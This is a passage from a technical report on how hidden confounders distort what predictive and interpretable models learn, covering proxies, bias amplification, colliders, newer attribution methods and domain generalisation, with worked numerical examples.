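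Treatment explains another of the paper's examples less well. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death jumps when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. If doctors started a helpful treatment below 80, the risk should drop there instead. Lengerich and colleagues take the jump as a sign that doctors were following a threshold, though they say prospective studies are needed to establish that thresholds cause these patterns.

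These patterns have been called confounding, but in this report's terms, a treatment that doctors give because of a blood test is a mediator. A model that has learned to treat severe sodium excess as safer than moderate excess may therefore be right about patients who receive current care, but it would be wrong about the same patients if they went untreated.

### Which distortions leave a visible sign

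These cases show three kinds of visible sign. Each can have other causes too.

| Sign | Example | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| An effect in the wrong direction | Larger discounts lower the predicted chance of renewal | The model uses the input to correct another input, or the expert's expectation is wrong |
| A jump, often at a round number | The risk of death rises suddenly at age 80 | There are few cases near the jump, or something else changes at that value |
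| A bend | The risk of death falls at very high creatinine | Someone entered missing values as a number, or the model has overfitted a few extreme cases |

The pneumonia data contain several false alarms of this kind. The curve for heart rate has an odd shape because 91% of patients have a recorded rate of 0, either because nobody measured it or because staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Risk also appears to fall after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to overfitting because so few patients were that old. They also found a small jump in risk at 67, which they thought might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement.

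The distortion is a greater problem when nothing in the explanation reveals it. In the small example, an expert who knows that X raises Y would become suspicious only if the learned slope were zero or negative, which requires U's direct effect on Y to be −2 or lower. U's actual effect is 2, so the slope has the sign the expert expects. If U's effect were −1, the slope would be 0.5, and X would seem less important than it is.

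The curve's shape would not reveal the distortion either. In the small example, the average of U rises in a straight line with X, so U's contribution is also a straight line, and adding it to another straight line produces no jump or bend. A hidden variable produces a jump only if its average contribution changes abruptly at some value of X, as it does when doctors follow a strict threshold.

The model that left out ability made this kind of error on the simulated wage data from the previous section. It put the value of a degree at about 3.0 instead of 2.0, and nothing about 3.0 looks suspicious. The false effect of ad spending is just as believable. As Dillon and colleagues point out, a firm could easily accept that advertising helps keep customers and find out otherwise only after spending the money.

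Treatment can also distort a risk curve without leaving visible signs. Lengerich and colleagues expect risk curves to become smoother as doctors tailor treatment to each patient. If doctors gave just enough treatment at each creatinine level to keep the risk constant, the curve would be flat. The model would have learned that creatinine has no effect on risk, and nothing in the plot would suggest that treatment was responsible.

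### Do interpretable models expose the problem?

Some researchers argue that hospitals should use interpretable models because their errors are visible. The asthma story supports this, since the team noticed the pattern only when a program produced it as a rule. But they noticed it because it contradicted something they already knew. As Caruana recalls in the AAAS abstract, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule."

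The chest pain effect is harder to recognise as a distortion than the asthma effect. It was larger in the later analysis, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the original project had not recognised it, even though people could read that project's rules and logistic regression. It is less obvious that a history of chest pain should not protect someone from dying of pneumonia, so a reader is less likely to question the effect.

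People can also see such patterns without an interpretable model. XGBoost is hard to read directly, but its SHAP plots showed the reversed effects of discounts and bug reports. To catch the distortion, someone must be able to see the direction and shape of each effect and know enough to question it.

Even a readable curve can mislead for reasons unrelated to hidden variables. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) describe several ways different sets of curves can represent the data equally well. For example, when two inputs carry much the same information, a model can divide an effect between them in many ways with little change in its predictions. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their own curves as causal, because some would change if they added or removed inputs and retrained the model.

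Someone can identify a suspicious effect without knowing the correct one. The researchers propose either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. Deleting the term removes asthma's effect on the predicted risk, although the doctors believe that asthma is dangerous. Redrawing it requires someone to choose how much asthma raises risk, and the data do not show how asthma patients would fare without intensive care. A monotone constraint, which would force the effect to be zero or positive, has the same limitation.

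### What newer attribution methods correct

Several recent methods aim to make explanations less misleading. Two of them deal mainly with suppressors, which are inputs that a model uses to remove irrelevant variation from another input. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so the model subtracts the part due to age to get a clearer signal of the disease. The model's output then depends on age, even though age is unrelated to the disease.

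*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatternGAM, a method for additive models. As the researchers' 2026 presentation explains, PatternGAM takes each curve from the fitted model, tests how well that curve predicts the outcome by itself, and rescales it to match. An input unrelated to the outcome ends up with a flat curve. In MIMIC data, the researchers found some inputs that had an effect in the model but were uninformative about death, and others that the model used in the opposite direction to their own relationship with death.

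The small example has an input of the second kind. When the model contains both X and E, it learns 3X − 2E, although a higher E goes with a higher Y. PatternGAM's rescaling step changes the slope on E from −2 to 1, which is E's true total effect. It also changes the slope on X from 3 to 2, which is closer to the causal effect but still twice as large. PatternGAM removes effects that have no association behind them, but the slope of 2 matches X's real association with Y, part of which comes from the hidden confounder.

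cc-Shapley, a method by Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, changes how SHAP-style values are calculated. An ordinary Shapley value measures how much the expected outcome changes when the model learns the value of an input, averaged over different sets of other inputs whose values it already knows. This can create false effects when one of those other inputs is a collider.

In the researchers' main example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading, and each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4. With an average breakfast of 60 units, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so a reading of 129 is ambiguous. But if the patient ate 110 units, 129 is exactly what the doctor would expect without diabetes. For a given reading, a large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, so ordinary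 Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective.

cc-Shapley avoids this by calculating what would happen if someone set the other inputs to their values instead of merely observing them. Setting the glucose level breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so the value for carbohydrates becomes zero. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley corrected the direction.

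The method needs a causal graph of the inputs and the outcome, and it assumes no hidden confounders exist outside that graph. It also sets only the inputs other than the one whose importance it measures. In the small example, X is the only input, so there is nothing else to set and the cc-Shapley value is 2 times X, the same as the ordinary value.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for estimating how much each recorded variable contributes to the confounding between a treatment and an outcome. The method starts with the raw difference between treated and untreated cases, measures how the bias changes when it adjusts for different sets of variables, and divides the total change among the variables.

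The method did well when the confounders were in the data. In simulations with 17 recorded variables, it ranked the five true confounders highest in repeated runs. When the researchers added artificial confounding to data from an HIV drug trial, it identified the responsible variables. In the original trial, which assigned treatment at random, it correctly found almost no confounding.

But ConfoundingSHAP defines bias as the distance from the estimate that adjusts for every recorded variable, so that estimate has zero bias by definition. In the wage data without ability, it would be about 3.0. The method would treat 3.0 as the true effect of a degree and would not count the extra 1.0 as confounding.

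None of the three methods can therefore correct for an unmeasured variable. A more accurate model would not help either. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that, under certain assumptions, even a perfectly accurate model's prediction changes when you change an input that does not itself affect the outcome but is a proxy for a missing direct cause of it. They can rule out some false causes by checking whether an input is unrelated to the outcome. That check would not rule out bug reports, because customers who report more bugs do renew more often.

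## Does adding one imperfect proxy help?

Correcting for a hidden confounder requires some information about it, and an analyst whose data lack the confounder can often find a related variable, such as a test score in place of ability. Adding such a proxy to the model usually moves the learned effect of X part of the way towards the causal effect and improves predictions of Y. But some variables improve predictions while moving the learned effect further from the causal effect, so better predictions do not show that an added variable is a good proxy.

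### How much of the bias a proxy removes

In the small example, X = U + E and Y = X + 2U + noise. The causal effect of X is 1, and a model without U learns 2. Suppose the analyst also records

W = U + M

where M is measurement error with mean 0 and variance s, unrelated to everything else. By the omitted variable bias formula, the bias in the coefficient on X is 2 times the slope on X in a regression of U on X and W. Call that slope a, and call the slope on W b. Var(X) is 2, Var(W) is 1 + s, and the covariances of U with X, of U with W, and of X with W are all 1. Least squares therefore requires

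2a + b = 1

a + (1 + s)b = 1

The solution is a = s / (1 + 2s) and b = 1 / (1 + 2s), so the bias is 2s / (1 + 2s). If the error variance s is 1, the bias falls from 1 to 2/3 and the learned effect is 1.67. If s is 0.25, the bias is 1/3 and the learned effect is 1.33.

The model's best estimate of a case's U is an average of the population mean, X and W, with weights proportional to their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. When s = 1, all three have a precision of 1, so X gets a third of the weight, compared with half when W is missing. When s = 0.25, W has a precision of 4 and X gets a sixth. The bias is 2 times the weight on X, so it disappears only if W measures U without error.

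A proxy has to measure the confounder very accurately to remove most of the bias. When s is 1, half the variance in W comes from U, but adding W removes only a third of the bias. To bring the bias down to 0.1, about 95% of the variance in W would have to come from U.

The proxy also helps less if X tracks U closely. If E had variance 0.1 instead of 1, the bias without a proxy would be 1.82, and adding W with s = 1 would reduce it only to 1.67.

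Residual confounding is the bias that remains after adjusting for W. It remains because U still varies among cases with the same W, and those with a higher X still tend to have a higher U. With s = 1, the variance of U given W is 1/2. A larger sample does not remove this bias, because it does not make any single reading of W more accurate.

Like the left stripe in the simulated images, W has no effect on Y, but its coefficient of 2/3 captures part of U's effect.

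### When the confounder is a yes-or-no variable

Many confounders and proxies are categories instead of numbers. In the night-light example, with invented figures, half of all children have a short-sighted parent. Of these children, 60% sleep with a light on and 40% become short-sighted. Of the other children, 20% sleep with a light on and 10% become short-sighted. The light has no effect, but 32.5% of the children who sleep with one on become short-sighted, compared with 20% of those who don't, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

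Suppose a survey asks whether a parent wears glasses, and the answer is yes for 80% of short-sighted parents and no for 80% of the others. Controlling for glasses with the adjustment formula reduces the difference to 8.6 points, which removes less than a third of the bias. If both rates were 95%, the difference would still be 2.8 points.

The errors in this survey are nondifferential, meaning the chance of a wrong answer depends only on the parents' true eyesight, not on the night light or the child's eyesight. Epidemiologists had long believed that adjusting for such a proxy of a yes-or-no confounder always gives an estimate between the crude one and the true one. The belief went back to a 1980 paper by Sander Greenland, but nobody had proved it, according to *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2011).

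The proof that adjusting for the proxy reduces bias relies on one extra condition: the confounder must change the average outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people. Under that condition, a more accurate proxy also leaves less bias, as long as the proxy is right at least half the time at each value of the confounder.

Without the condition, the belief can be false. In their counterexample, the confounder raises the risk of the outcome from 2.3% to 11.5% among treated people but lowers it from 9.1% to 0.5% among untreated people. The proxy flags everyone who has the confounder, but also a quarter of those who don't. The true risk ratio is 1.246 and the crude one is 1.244, but the ratio after adjusting for the proxy is 1.203. Adjustment makes the estimate worse only because the crude ratio happened to be so close to the truth. The bias in the odds ratio shrinks if the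 proxy also misses some people who have the confounder, and it reaches zero when the proxy flags only 68% of them.

Ogburn and VanderWeele expect such reversals to be uncommon but give a possible real case. The drug thiazide lowers blood pressure in most people but can worsen diabetes, so it might raise the risk of high blood pressure among diabetics. In a study of diabetes and blood pressure, thiazide would then be a confounder with opposite effects in people with and without diabetes. The condition isn't needed if the question is only how treatment affected the people who received it. Ogburn and VanderWeele proved that, for this question, the adjusted estimate always lies between the crude estimate and the true effect.

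In *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, Peña (2020) proved that the data can show that the condition holds or that it is false, even though the confounder is hidden. Ogburn and VanderWeele had thought that the data could only show that it was false. At each value of the proxy, the average outcome is a mixture of the averages for people with and without the confounder. Because the proxy's errors do not depend on treatment, changing the value of the proxy shifts the mixture in the same direction among treated and untreated people. So if the outcome rises with the proxy in both groups, the confounder must also affect the outcome in the same direction in both.

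The invented survey passes this check. Among children with a night light, 22.9% are short-sighted if no parent wears glasses and 37.7% if one does. Among children without a light, the figures are 13.3% and 30%. The adjusted estimate therefore lies between the crude estimate and the true effect, so the true effect is at most 8.6 points. The analyst learns the direction of the remaining bias but not its size. The conclusion also assumes that the errors are nondifferential and that there is no other confounder, and the check tests neither assumption.

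Peña also generated 10,000 random versions of the problem. The adjusted estimate lay between the crude estimate and the true effect in about 94% of them, including all 4,891 that met the condition and 4,460 of the 5,109 that did not. But it was usually closer to the crude estimate than to the true effect. Peña warns that the random versions may not resemble the cases that epidemiologists study. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) identifies some cases that fail the condition and still give an estimate in between, but recognising them requires information about the hidden confounder.

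The guarantee is weaker for confounders with more than two levels. Ogburn and VanderWeele cite work by Hermann Brenner, who showed that adjusting for a misclassified version of such a confounder can increase the bias or reverse its direction. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) describes later papers that each give conditions or counterexamples for particular kinds of variable.

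### What a small change after adjustment can mean

Analysts sometimes judge residual confounding by how much an association weakens when they adjust for the confounders they measured. *Risk factors for multimorbidity of cardiovascular diseases*, an analysis of the Million Women Study, uses a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much a risk factor improves the model's fit. For most risk factors, adjustment reduced the statistic by up to about 50%, and the researchers concluded that residual confounding was unlikely to explain all of the associations. For physical activity, the statistic fell by 85% to 90%, and because the study had measured the other factors with some error, the researchers saw substantial potential for residual confounding.

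If adjusting for a proxy greatly weakens an association, there is good reason to suspect confounding, but a small drop is less reassuring than it looks. If X in the small example had no effect, so that Y = 2U + noise, the entire association would come from confounding. Adjusting for W would then reduce the likelihood-ratio statistic for X by about 51% if W's error variance were 1, but by only 19% if it were 4. So when an association barely weakens, there may be little confounding, or the proxy may be poor. Telling these apart requires outside knowledge of how accurately the study measured the confounders.

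### Variables that make the estimate worse

Some variables that look like useful controls push the estimate further from the truth. In the small example, adding E as an input raised the learned effect from 2 to 3. Adding a recorded variable V that accounts for half of E's variance also raises the learned effect, but by less. V is unrelated to U and affects Y only through X. In the subscription business, V might be the generosity of the salesperson who sets the discount, if the firm assigns salespeople at random.

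Among cases with the same V, U contributes 1 to the variance of X and the rest of E contributes 1/2, so the slope of U on X is 1 / 1.5, or 2/3. This raises the bias from 1 to 1.33 and the learned effect to 2.33.

This is called bias amplification. V is an instrumental variable, and *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* cites earlier work showing that adjusting for such a variable can amplify bias under general conditions. The analyst can instead use V to estimate the causal effect. Because V can affect Y only by changing X, the effect equals the ratio Cov(V, Y) / Cov(V, X). In the example, both covariances are 0.5, so the ratio gives the correct effect of 1.

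Real variables are often part proxy and part instrument. Let P = kU + V, where k sets how strongly P reflects the confounder. With P as an input, the bias is

(1 − k) / (k² − k + 0.75)

This is 1.33 when k is 0 and exactly 1 when k is 0.5. In the second case, adding P doesn't change the bias, even though P's correlation with U is about 0.58. When k is 1, the bias is zero because P contains everything through which U affects X. Whether a variable is a good control therefore depends on both its correlation with the confounder and how much of its remaining variation drives X.

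A proxy that X affects fails for another reason. For example, a CD4 count taken after HIV treatment has started reflects the treatment as well as the patient's underlying condition. In the small example, let the proxy be

W = U + hX + M

with an error variance of 1. A model with X and this W can reconstruct the original proxy by subtracting hX, so it makes the same predictions as before. But the coefficient on X changes to 5/3 − 2h/3. If h is 2, the learned effect is 0.33, and if h is −1, it is 2.33. It happens to equal the true effect of 1 if h is 1, but the analyst doesn't know h. The coefficient compares cases with the same W, and if h is positive, a case with a higher X can have the same W only if U or the measurement error is lower.

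Controlling for a collider, a common effect of X and Y, can do even more damage. Let C = X + Y + an independent error with variance 1. A model with X and C as inputs learns

Y = −0.25X + 0.75C

so X appears to lower Y. For a given total of X and Y, more of one means less of the other, and the model picks up this trade-off.

Adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable was recorded before X. The variable may be a common effect of two hidden causes, one of which affects X and the other Y. If those causes are unrelated, they do not confound the effect of X on Y. However, they are related among cases with the same value of the earlier variable, so adjusting for it opens a back-door path that had been closed.

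### Better predictions from the same variables

All of these variables improve predictions, including those that badly distort the learned effect. The table shows the mean squared error in the original population and in a new one where the average of U is 2 instead of 0 and everything else works as before.

| Inputs | Learned effect of X (true effect: 1) | Error in the original population | Error in the new population |
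|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| X and a proxy with error variance 1 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 4.11 |
| X and a proxy with error variance 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.11 |
| X and the instrument V | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.11 |
| X and a proxy that X affects (h = 2) | 0.33 | 2.33 | 4.11 |
| X and the collider C | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Three of the models have identical errors in both populations, but their learned effects are 0.33, 1.67 and 2.33, so nobody could choose between them by accuracy, even with test data from the new population. The model with the collider has the smallest errors, but its learned effect has the wrong sign. In practice, it would also be useless for forecasting, because C is known only after Y.

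The new population is harder to predict because its U is higher, which makes the average outcome at every value of X 2 units higher than the model with X alone predicts. Adding the proxy W with error variance 1 reduces this gap to 1.33, because W is also higher in the new population and raises the predictions.

A model that uses only X with its true causal slope of 1 does much worse, with an error of 5 in the original population and 21 in the new one. When someone assigned X at random, the causal slope did better than the biased one. The causal slope is therefore the better choice when a change breaks the link between X and U, and the biased slope is better when U changes but the link stays intact.

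A proxy helps in a new place only if it still measures the confounder in the same way. Suppose U stays the same, but a different test raises every reading of W by 2 units. The model with the noisier proxy then has an error of 4.11, versus 3 for the model without the proxy.

### Do causal inputs predict better in new places?

Many machine-learning researchers have expected models that use only the causes of an outcome to work better in new places. Two assumptions support this idea: the data include all the direct causes, and the inputs may change from place to place but the process that produces the outcome does not. If both hold, a model built on the causes has the lowest worst-case error, however much the inputs change. A hidden confounder violates the first assumption because it is a cause of the outcome that is missing from the data.

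Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, such as different groups of people, so the researchers could train a model in some domains and test it in another. They used published research to sort the inputs into overlapping groups. For diabetes, for example:

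- **Causal** inputs almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it, such as education and past smoking.
- **Arguably causal** inputs include all of these, plus inputs such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also change because of it.
- **Anti-causal** inputs are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure.

In all 16 tasks, models given every available input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, models given only the causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

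This result probably reflects, in part, how much information the inputs contained rather than whether they were causal. The causal groups were deliberately strict and often tiny. For predicting deaths in hospital, the researchers labelled 5 of 7,491 inputs as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. A better test is to add inputs that are clearly not causes. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. Used alone, the anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones.

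The one odd result came from the task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, from the model's inputs improved accuracy in the new domain, although the skill almost certainly affects whether pupils answer correctly.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the study did not check which inputs had a stable relationship with the outcome before grouping them. Some non-causal inputs had a stable relationship and several causal ones did not, so it is unsurprising that the full models did well. On this view, the results show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation fail in these datasets. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, saying that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind.

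### Hidden confounding as an explanation

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes that hidden confounders explain the pattern. In its model, a hidden variable U affects both the inputs X and the outcome Y, and the distribution of U differs between environments, such as US states. The relationship between X and Y then differs too, even if the relationship among X, Y and U is the same everywhere.

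They measure a model's success by I(Y; Ŷ), the mutual information between the outcome and the prediction, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With Env for the environment, they show that I(Y; Ŷ) equals

I(X; Y | Env) − ½ I(X; Env | Y) + ½ I(Y; Env) + ½ I(X; Env) − ½ I(Y; Env | X) − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

Here I(X; Y | Env) is the information the inputs contain about the outcome within an environment. I(Y; Env | X), called concept shift, is how much the outcome still depends on the environment once the inputs are known. I(X; Y | Ŷ) is the information about the outcome that is in the inputs but missing from the prediction.

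One of their propositions covers inputs that neither affect the outcome nor result from it but still carry information about it, such as a proxy for U. Adding these inputs increases I(X; Y | Env) and reduces concept shift. In the small example, adding the proxy likewise shrinks the gap in the new population from 2 to 1.33.

According to a further proposition, the four terms with a half are supposed to cancel if U affects both the inputs and the outcome, and either all the inputs affect the outcome or all of them result from it. A model should then learn the relationships specific to each environment instead of one that holds everywhere.

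That cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose U is constant within each environment, X = U and Y = X + U. Nothing varies within an environment, so I(X; Y | Env) is zero. A perfect model misses no information, so I(X; Y | Ŷ) is also zero. The shortened formula then gives a perfect model a score of zero. The case for adding proxies does not depend on this step, but the advice to learn environment-specific relationships has less support than the proposition suggests.

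Reddy and colleagues illustrate that advice with simulated data in which Y rises with X in every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X, recovers the upward slope. Adding a proxy for U improves predictions further. In another simulation with a known hidden confounder, the error falls as they add more proxies.

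They also trained five methods on eight real datasets, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of inputs. XGBoost and the neural network are standard methods, and the other three are designed to perform stably across environments. The table shows the average accuracy in new environments.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
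| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREx | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

Every method does better with all inputs than with the causal ones alone. Most of the gain usually comes from the arguably causal inputs, many of which may be real causes. Adding the remaining inputs raises XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points and slightly lowers the accuracy of three other methods. These averages give little direct evidence that non-causal inputs help by acting as proxies for a hidden confounder.

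The evidence for hidden confounders in these datasets is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues point out that the inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between them all differ across environments, as they would if a hidden confounder had shifted. Other differences between environments could produce the same pattern. Their estimates of concept shift are too high to take literally. For seven of the eight datasets they lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but the outcomes are yes-or-no, and the mutual information between a yes-or-no variable and anything else cannot exceed 1 bit.

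The small example and the simulations show that the mechanism itself is sound, and other researchers have built methods on it. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use proxies to adapt a model to a population in which a hidden confounder has a different distribution, without reconstructing the confounder. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, address the harder case where no data from the new population are available during training. According to Reddy and colleagues, this method trains a separate predictor for each value of the confounder. It needs discrete proxies and assumes that every value of the confounder in the new population also occurred in the training data.

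## Does a second copy of a proxy, or a second proxy, recover more?

In the small example, adding the proxy W = U + M with an error variance of 1 lowers the learned effect of X from 2 to 1.67. The true effect is 1, so a bias of 2/3 remains. To remove it, an analyst might enter W a second time or measure the confounder again. Let the second measurement be

Z = U + N

where N is a new error with variance 1, unrelated to everything else. (Here Z stands only for this second proxy, not for the other inputs in general.) Statisticians call such a measurement a replicate. It helps, but how much depends on how the analyst uses it.

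| Added to a model that already has X and W | Learned effect of X (true effect: 1) | Mean squared error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| An exact copy of W | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| The replicate Z, as an ordinary input | 1.5 | 2 |
| The replicate Z, in a two-stage method | 1 | 2.33 |

The two-stage method recovers the causal effect exactly, but it predicts less accurately than the model that takes Z as another input.

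### An exact copy adds no information

A linear model with X, W and a copy of W predicts aX + b₁W + b₂W, which equals aX + (b₁ + b₂)W. Any two weights that add up to 2/3 therefore fit equally well, such as 2/3 and 0, or 10 and −9.33. The coefficient on X is 5/3 in every case.

A copy of W doesn't let more flexible models do better, because they could calculate the same things from X and W alone. But many training methods favour simpler models as well as better fits, and a copy can change which models count as simple.

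**Ridge regression** minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A weight of 2/3 on one column adds a penalty of 4λ/9, but two weights of 1/3 add only 2λ/9, so ridge splits the weight equally between copies. With k copies, a total weight of b adds a penalty of λb²/k, so the effective penalty on W is 1/k of what it is with one copy.

This changes the coefficient on X too. With λ = 1, it is 1.125 if W appears once and 1.08 if W appears twice, and it approaches 1 as the number of copies grows. That looks like a cure, but it is a coincidence. If the true effect of X were 3 instead of 1, the coefficient would be 2.38 with one W and 2.31 with two, and it would approach 2.2. The copies would make the estimate worse. They make W cheaper to use, so the model relies on it more and on X less, whatever the true effect is. (Some methods for data with many inputs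 make deliberate use of this by penalising two copies of every input differently.)

**The lasso** penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A weight of 2/3 incurs the same penalty whether it is on one column or split between two, so the copy changes neither the predictions nor the coefficient on X. The split is arbitrary. A program that starts from zero and updates one coefficient at a time will give all the weight to the first copy it reaches, and someone reading the output might conclude that the other copy is irrelevant.

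**Boosted trees** can do either. Explainable boosting machines rotate through the inputs, so they use both copies. In *Monotone models*, a discussion on InterpretML's GitHub page, Garve posted a short test. The code draws 10,000 cases with two independent inputs, sets the outcome to their sum, and then adds a copy of the first input. In the fitted model, each copy was half as important as the second input, although the first and second inputs affect the outcome equally. Garve's point was that users need to deal with correlated inputs themselves. If someone constrains only one of the copies, the model can also violate that constraint through the other.

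Greedy boosting instead builds each tree on whichever input reduces the error most. Two exact copies always tie, so the program's tie-breaking rule decides which one gets the credit.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches on real data, where inputs overlap without being exact copies. One dataset covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and the models predict who will reoffend. The rotating and greedy versions were almost equally accurate, with losses of 0.586 and 0.589, but the rotating version showed clear effects of race and gender, while the greedy version showed little or none. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about racial bias depending on which version they examined. Removing race from the rotating version raised its loss by only 0.1%, which suggests that other inputs carry most of the same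 information.

Random forests usually choose each split from a random subset of the inputs. If that subset is a single input, the proxy W is the candidate at half the splits when the inputs are X and W, and at two-thirds when W is included twice. Each copy gets a smaller share of the importance than W had alone, but the two copies together get a larger share.

### Importance scores under duplication

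Several published scores measure how much each input contributes to a model's accuracy, and they treat copies differently. In the small example, the variance of Y is 11. X alone explains 8 of this, W alone explains 4.5, and together they explain 8.67. These figures are enough to calculate three kinds of score:

- A leave-one-out score measures how much the error rises when the analyst drops an input and refits the model. *Feature Importance* (2023) discusses this score and notes that correlation between inputs distorts both it and Shapley values.
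- A Shapley score averages the gain from adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023) builds on this rule, with its own measure of dependence in place of explained variance.
- A maximum score takes the largest gain that the input brings to any set of other inputs. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) contains a proof that duplicating an input leaves this kind of score unchanged.

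| Score | X, without the copy | W, without the copy | X, with the copy | Each W, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4.17 | 0.67 | 4.17 | 0 |
| Shapley | 6.08 | 2.58 | 5.44 | 1.61 |
| Maximum | 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.5 |

The leave-one-out score makes both copies look useless, because the model can use one when the other is left out. Shapley scores must add up to the total that the inputs explain, and a copy does not increase that total. But the two copies together score 3.22, compared with 2.58 for W alone, and the difference comes out of X's score even though the model's predictions have not changed.

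None of these scores depends on why two columns are identical. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give the example of a video and an unauthorised copy on the same platform. They argue that the original creator should get all the credit, and that a score therefore needs a causal graph of the inputs. By that standard, neither W nor its copy should get any credit in the small example, because neither affects Y.

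### A replicate with its own error

The replicate Z does add information, because its error is independent of W's. With k proxies that each have an error variance of 1, X's weight in the model's estimate of U is 1/(k + 2), so the bias is

2 / (k + 2)

One proxy leaves a bias of 0.67, two leave 0.5 and three leave 0.4. Reducing the bias to 0.1 would take 18 proxies. The first few help most, and no finite number eliminates the bias.

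This assumes that the errors are independent, which is often untrue of repeated measurements. If a laboratory tests the same blood sample twice, both results reflect whatever was unusual about the patient at that moment. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging more proxies never reduces the error variance below 0.5. Even an unlimited number would then leave a bias of 0.5, the same as with two independent proxies. An exact copy is the extreme case, because its error has a correlation of 1 with the original's.

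### Using two proxies in two stages

The analyst can do much better with the same three columns, X, W and Z, by giving the two proxies different jobs:

1. Regress W on X and Z, and use the result to predict W for each case. In the small example, the prediction is Ŵ = (X + Z)/3.
2. Regress Y on X and Ŵ, leaving out W itself. The result is X + 2Ŵ.

The coefficient on X is exactly 1, the causal effect.

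The method works because U affects both W and Y. Among cases with the same X and Z, the average of W equals the average of U, since W's own error averages out. The average of Y is X plus twice that average of U. Ŵ therefore estimates the part of U that X and Z can predict, which is the only part that could bias this regression. Using W itself in the second step would bring back both its error and the bias.

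It may seem strange that Ŵ can help, since it is built entirely from X and Z. Separate regressions of Y and W on these two variables make the reason clearer:

Y ≈ (5/3)X + (2/3)Z

W ≈ (1/3)X + (1/3)Z

Z does not affect Y or W, so its coefficient in each regression is nonzero only because Z carries information about U. Its coefficient for Y is twice its coefficient for W, so U's direct effect on Y must be twice its effect on W. X does not affect W either, so its coefficient of 1/3 for W also comes entirely from U. The part of X's coefficient for Y that comes from U must be twice as large, or 2/3. Subtracting that from X's full coefficient of 5/3 leaves 1, which is X's own effect on Y.

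The analyst doesn't need to know how accurate either proxy is. If Z had more error, both of its coefficients would shrink in the same proportion, so their ratio would still be 2.

An exact copy of W cannot serve as Z. The first step would predict W perfectly, so Ŵ would equal W, and the second step would be the ordinary regression from before, with a coefficient of 1.67. The method relies on the two proxies having nothing in common except U, but a copy also shares all of W's error.

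The instrument V from the previous section, however, can take Z's place. V raised the learned effect to 2.33 when used as an ordinary control, but in the two-stage method it gives exactly 1, because V becomes related to U among cases with the same X. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues point out that even an imperfect instrument, one related to the hidden confounder, can be used this way.

This estimate is less precise than the one the analyst gets by adding both proxies to the model. With 100 cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 1 ± 0.62, compared with 1.5 ± 0.24 when both proxies are added. With 10,000 cases, the intervals shrink to about 1 ± 0.06 and 1.5 ± 0.02.

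### What happens if a proxy breaks the rules

The two-stage method can also fail badly. The table compares it with an ordinary regression on X, W and Z under changes to the small example.

| Change to the example | Two-stage estimate | Ordinary estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| The errors of W and Z have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Each unit of Z raises Y by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
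| Each unit of X raises W by 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

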